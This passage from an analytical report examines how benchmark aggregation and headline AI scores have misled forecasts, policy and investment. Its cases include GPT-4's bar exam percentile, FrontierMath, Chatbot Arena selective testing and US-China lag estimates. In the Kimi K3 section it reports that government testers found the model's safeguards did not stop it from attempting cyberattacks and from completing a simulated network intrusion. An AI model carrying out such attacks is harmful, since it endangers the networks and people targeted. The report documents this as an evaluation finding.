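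A strict score wouldn't necessarily lower a forecast, because it can grow faster than the average score, as it did in relative terms between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The choice of curve probably matters more. Todd blames some of his low forecasts on treating a rise from 2% to 4% as trivial, when it is proportionally as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. On Tier 4, a straight line through 5% in July 2025 and 38% in early 2026 would have predicted about 65% for September 2026. The S-shaped curve that Epoch AI originally used for its index would have predicted about 80%. Allowing for the faulty problems as well would have raised that to about 94%, close to the actual 97.6%. The right curve is easy to choose in hindsight, and nobody knew in early 2026 how many problems were faulty. But both corrections raise the forecast, whereas a cautious adjustment would have lowered it.

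A lower index would have improved some forecasts of AI's practical effects and worsened others. It might have made the economists less confident that AI would save developers time, but it would also have made the revenue forecasts less accurate. Even halving the economists' prediction would have left them expecting a time saving of about 20%, when AI actually slowed the developers down. They lacked evidence about how often developers could use the AI's suggestions without redoing the work, which a small pilot study could have provided. Anyone who needs a margin of safety can still choose a suitable quantile after making the forecast as accurate as possible.

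## What misleading headline numbers have done in policy and investment

A wrong number does harm only if somebody acts on it. Supporters of conservative scores often argue that inflated numbers are more dangerous than understated ones, because they lead companies, investors and governments to trust AI systems with work the systems cannot do. The known cases partly support this argument, but in most of them the problem was how someone chose or ran the tests, which no aggregation rule can correct.

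### Claims that were too high

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, which US law graduates must pass to practise. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, found that this percentile came close to holding only in comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. As Tech Brew (2024) explains, that group seems to contain many people who had failed the previous July, and it scores well below the usual candidates. Compared with a July group, the same result falls to about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

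The comparisons that placed GPT-4 at the 90th and 69th percentiles on the bar exam used the same score, 297, which is high enough to pass in every jurisdiction. A strict aggregation rule might have lowered that score slightly, since the essays were the weaker part, but the 90th-percentile figure would still have come from an unrepresentative group. The 90th-percentile claim alarmed many lawyers, but there is no clear evidence that anyone lost money or made a bad decision because of the difference between the two percentiles.

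The second case involves FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of advanced mathematics. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of the problems. According to The Decoder, the public learned on the same day that OpenAI had helped fund the benchmark. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored only about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) treats the discrepancy as a reason to examine benchmark claims more closely.

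Epoch AI, quoted by BusinessGhana, offered several possible explanations for the gap between its score and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed the model more computing power per problem, or run a different set of problems (180 in the older version of the benchmark, 290 in the newer one). The o3 that OpenAI released was also a different model from the one it had announced; the released model was tuned for chat and used less computing power. OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher figure became the headline.

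To interpret the 25.2%, readers needed to know which model OpenAI had tested and how much computing power it had used. Reporting the lower confidence bound would not have closed the gap between that figure and the released model's score. If the 25.2% came from 180 problems, the bound is about 19%, still nearly twice what the released model scored. A strict aggregation rule would not have helped either, because this was a single test.

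The inflated figure did little harm to forecasts, since the AI Digest survey's median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right even though some respondents had seen the December claim. Better models surpassed the claimed score within a year. The clearest documented damage was to trust. Epoch AI admitted in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding arrangements, and it promised better disclosure.

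### Choosing the best of many versions

In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score that put it second on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous answers. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the model people could download. When the leaderboard's operators tested the downloadable version, it ranked far lower, behind several models that were months old. They said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

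*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a wider problem on the same site. A few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. A 100-point lead means that users should prefer the higher-scoring model in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for equal models. In experiments on the real site, even submitting identical models more than once could give a developer an advantage, because scores depend partly on luck.

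Strict rules don't remove this kind of inflation. If selective testing inflates every result by 10%, every power mean rises by 10% too. The effect is different when a developer inflates only some of its results. The table uses the system from earlier sections, which scores 90, 90 and 30.

| Results reported | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 30 (accurate) | 70 | 54 |
| 100, 100, 30 (best results inflated) | 76.7 | 56.3 |
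| 90, 90, 40 (worst result inflated) | 73.3 | 63.5 |

A strict score protects buyers well against developers who exaggerate their best results. But developers who know that buyers rely on it will probably focus on finding a flattering version of their worst test, because ten extra points there add more than nine points to the harmonic mean.

### When regulators stepped in

The clearest financial harm comes from companies that overstated what their products did. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged he raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers overseas completed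 them by hand.

Another 2025 case concerned Workado, which advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the Federal Trade Commission, independent tests on general writing found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than chance. The commission said the company had trained the underlying model only on academic text, although customers used the tool on all kinds of writing.

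A strict score across types of writing could have exposed Workado's weakness, but only if somebody had tested those types. If the company had tested only academic text, every aggregation rule would have given about the same number. No rule could have helped with Nate, because the alleged figure didn't describe the product at all.

These cases may also make optimistic errors look more common than they are. The law punishes companies that deceive investors or customers by exaggerating, which produces charges, fines and court records. Nobody is prosecuted for honestly underestimating AI, so the harm from that mistake is much harder to find.

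### Numbers that were too low

The best-known pessimistic number is from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in August 2025. It claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and many news stories reported this as a 95% failure rate for company pilots. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 business leaders and reviewed about 300 public AI projects.

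The study's own figures do not support the headlines. For AI tools built for a particular task, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 80% that ran no pilot could not have had one fail. The 5% also excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which nearly 40% of organisations reported using.

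The sample was also small. If the 5% means about three of the 52 organisations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. The researchers looked for a marked effect on productivity or profit, which a useful tool might not produce within a few months.

On August 19, as the report spread, the Nasdaq fell by about 1.5%, Nvidia by 3.5% and the software company Palantir by 9%. Journalists linked the falls to the report. But OpenAI's chief executive had also just said investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the head of the US central bank, so any estimate of how much the report contributed is conjecture.

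Academic papers can report accurate results and still make AI look weaker than it is, because they test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. The median paper tested models about 10 points below the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. Roughly half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a doctor who read one could easily conclude that no current system could do a task when the researchers had tested only a cheap or outdated one.

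The size of the gap is uncertain. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could check stated when the tests took place, so they had to estimate the date for the rest. Among 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they cannot say how many of the conclusions were wrong, and they do not trace any bad decision to these papers.

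A strict score would make this problem worse because it gives the most weight to the abilities that older models lacked, and those are often the ones that have improved most. Stating the model, its settings and the test date would help readers much more.

### Measuring a rival's lag in months

Governments use composite scores to compare countries as well as products. The US standards agency NIST says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. After CAISI first evaluated the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that DeepSeek "lags far behind" and that its weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Tom's Hardware noted that the tests did not include DeepSeek's newest model.

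CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. It used nine benchmarks in five domains and weighted the domains equally. Its statistical model resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but is simpler, because the chance of success rises equally steeply with capability on every task. In both, strong results can offset weak ones.

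DeepSeek's own selection of benchmarks made DeepSeek V4 look only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of those benchmarks were private. DeepSeek V4 did about as well as the best US models on public mathematics tests, but much worse on visual puzzles, cybersecurity and private software tasks.

CAISI published enough detail to show roughly how a different aggregation rule would change the results. The table below averages the benchmarks within each domain, then combines the five domains in four ways. These are new calculations from percentage scores, so they only approximate CAISI's method.

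| Rule across the five domains | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek as a share of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest domain | 98 | 94 | 96 | 98% |
| Arithmetic mean | 83 | 71 | 63 | 76% |
| Harmonic mean | 82 | 67 | 54 | 66% |
| Lowest domain | 71 | 46 | 32 | 45% |

DeepSeek appears further behind GPT-5.5 under stricter rules because its results are more uneven. A strict score might falsely reassure an American official who fears that China will catch up, but it would be a sensible warning for a company that planned to use DeepSeek for everything. The lowest-domain figure is especially uncertain because CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the tests.

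Sampling error hardly matters here. On CAISI's capability scale, GPT-5.5 scores 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scores 800, each with a margin of 28 points. If the 460-point gap represents about eight months of progress, 28 points represent about two weeks. The choice of benchmarks, by contrast, moved the estimate by six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag in cybersecurity alone. On 70 tests of narrow skills, it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.5, released about five months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The institute put the general lag for the best open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, and found a somewhat longer lag on long tasks.

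Other organisations give the US-China AI gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. The gap was around 3% by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. Yet in late November Ahmed (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

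Different figures for the gap between two models can all be correct. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 2% in mathematics, where both were close to full marks, and by 55% in cybersecurity. Percentage gaps shrink as models approach the top of a test, even if the weaker model is still months behind on harder problems. Measuring the gap in months avoids this problem, but the result depends on how fast the leading models have been improving.

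### Kimi K3 and the argument over regulation

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the model took first place on a leaderboard for front-end coding (building what users see on a website). In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks cites that ranking, along with near-frontier scores on other benchmarks, as evidence that the United States could lose the AI race if it required government approval for new models.

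According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), policymakers previously "took comfort" in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, including CAISI's estimate of eight months. This is the closest thing to a documented harm from underrating Chinese AI, but Axios doesn't identify any decision that officials delayed because of those estimates.

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a very different impression. The institutes tested the model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading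 US models.

Neither headline described overall capability. Sacks relied heavily on a ranking for one kind of programming, and the institutes acknowledged that Kimi K3's composite cybersecurity score rested on one benchmark. A strict score across both fields would have put Kimi K3 well behind the US leaders. That might have weakened Sacks's argument about the race, but would also have hidden a result that matters for security.

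Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. If it is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. But for a danger of this kind, officials should care more about the one success than about the average of 17 steps. The Decoder reports that AISI warned against complacency because nobody can recall an open model after its release.

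Members of Congress used the episode to argue for other action. Senator Cotton (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models. Representative Khanna (2026) quoted the institutes' finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, and complained that CAISI no longer published some of its results on Chinese models. That finding was about what the model would agree to do, which the lag in months does not measure.

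### Do capability scores move money?

Investors reacted to Kimi K3 before the government tests came out. The day after its release, shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% despite a 77% rise in quarterly operating profit, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9%, according to Fortune (2026). The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.4%, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Chip shares had already been falling, so the release accounts for only part of these losses.

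The more reassuring government assessment on July 23 did not stop the decline. Roytburg (2026), in *'A lot of panic around the AI investment'*, reports that by July 28 the main index of US chip shares was in its fourth straight losing session, so the run began the day the assessment appeared. Either investors ignored it or other news mattered more.

A larger shock had followed DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. In both cases, shareholders lost money because a model seemed better or cheaper than they had expected. An index that underrated Chinese models would have left them less prepared.

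These episodes raise the question of whether investors generally respond to capability scores. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied US government bonds around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

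They judged whether each release was good news by using forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus of when general AI would arrive. The median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in interest rates was concentrated around the first group. Across all 30 releases, after correction for testing many kinds of bond, a fall this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time in the 15-day window, but 13% in the 30-day one. A second method, which makes weaker assumptions about release dates, gave 8% and 15%. This is fair evidence that investors notice AI progress, but why rates fell is unclear. Investors might expect slower growth in consumption, for example, or wealthy people who gain from AI might be buying more safe bonds.

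Other studies point to a similar reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that shares with high exposure to AI did better than those with low exposure around 29 major releases. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that bond yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open ones. Investors therefore seem to care about both how capable a model is and who can use it, the second of which no capability score includes.

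None of these studies measures the effect of a capability score. Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) comes closer by examining 392 occasions on which a model set a new benchmark record. Its summary concludes that markets do not react, but its results table lists statistically significant share-price changes for all four companies it includes. Google's shares rose 2.4%, for example, while Microsoft's, used as a proxy for OpenAI, fell 1.3%.

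Neither conclusion is safe. The analysis follows share prices for 13 trading days around each of 169 records for OpenAI. That adds up to about 2,200 days, but the period had only about 760, so the same price movements are counted roughly three times, which makes chance results look significant. New models also arrive with new prices, partnerships and advertising, any of which could move the share price.

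The best evidence that scores matter commercially is about sales. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between them. A leading model's share of revenue halved within 12 weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year, mostly because rivals released newer models. The speed of the decline was close to

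sensitivity of demand to capability × growth in rivals' capability

where capability is a composite score estimated from many benchmarks.

Subtracting 10 points from every model's score would not change this prediction, because rivals' growth would stay the same. Halving every score would not change it either, because rivals' growth would halve but estimated demand would become twice as sensitive to each point. A strict rule matters for such forecasts only if it changes the relative gaps between models, as it did for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5.

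The marketplace's customers switch more easily than large companies do, so most models probably lose value more slowly elsewhere. The market was also growing about twelvefold in a year, so a leading model that was still on sale after a year typically earned almost as much as before, despite its tiny share. Zhang and colleagues measure revenue, and no published study seems to measure how much investment depends on capability scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes a link between the two in a simulation, but lists it as an assumption.

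A useful study would compare each new model's score with what past trends predicted, since share prices should already reflect expected progress. It would also need releases where the average and a strict score gave different signals, because otherwise it could not show which kind of score investors followed.

Very large sums depend on these expectations. Zhang and colleagues cite forecasts that capital spending by the four largest US cloud providers would exceed $500 billion in 2026. Most AI investment goes into data centres and their chips.

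A lower capability score would not necessarily make this spending safer. An investor needs to know whether a data centre will earn back its cost, and a more capable model can raise or lower those earnings. It may attract more customers, or it may reduce demand for computing by doing the same work with fewer chips, as investors feared after DeepSeek released R1. An investor who would lose more by overestimating revenue than by underestimating it has good reason to use a low revenue forecast, but lowering the capability score is an unreliable way to get one.
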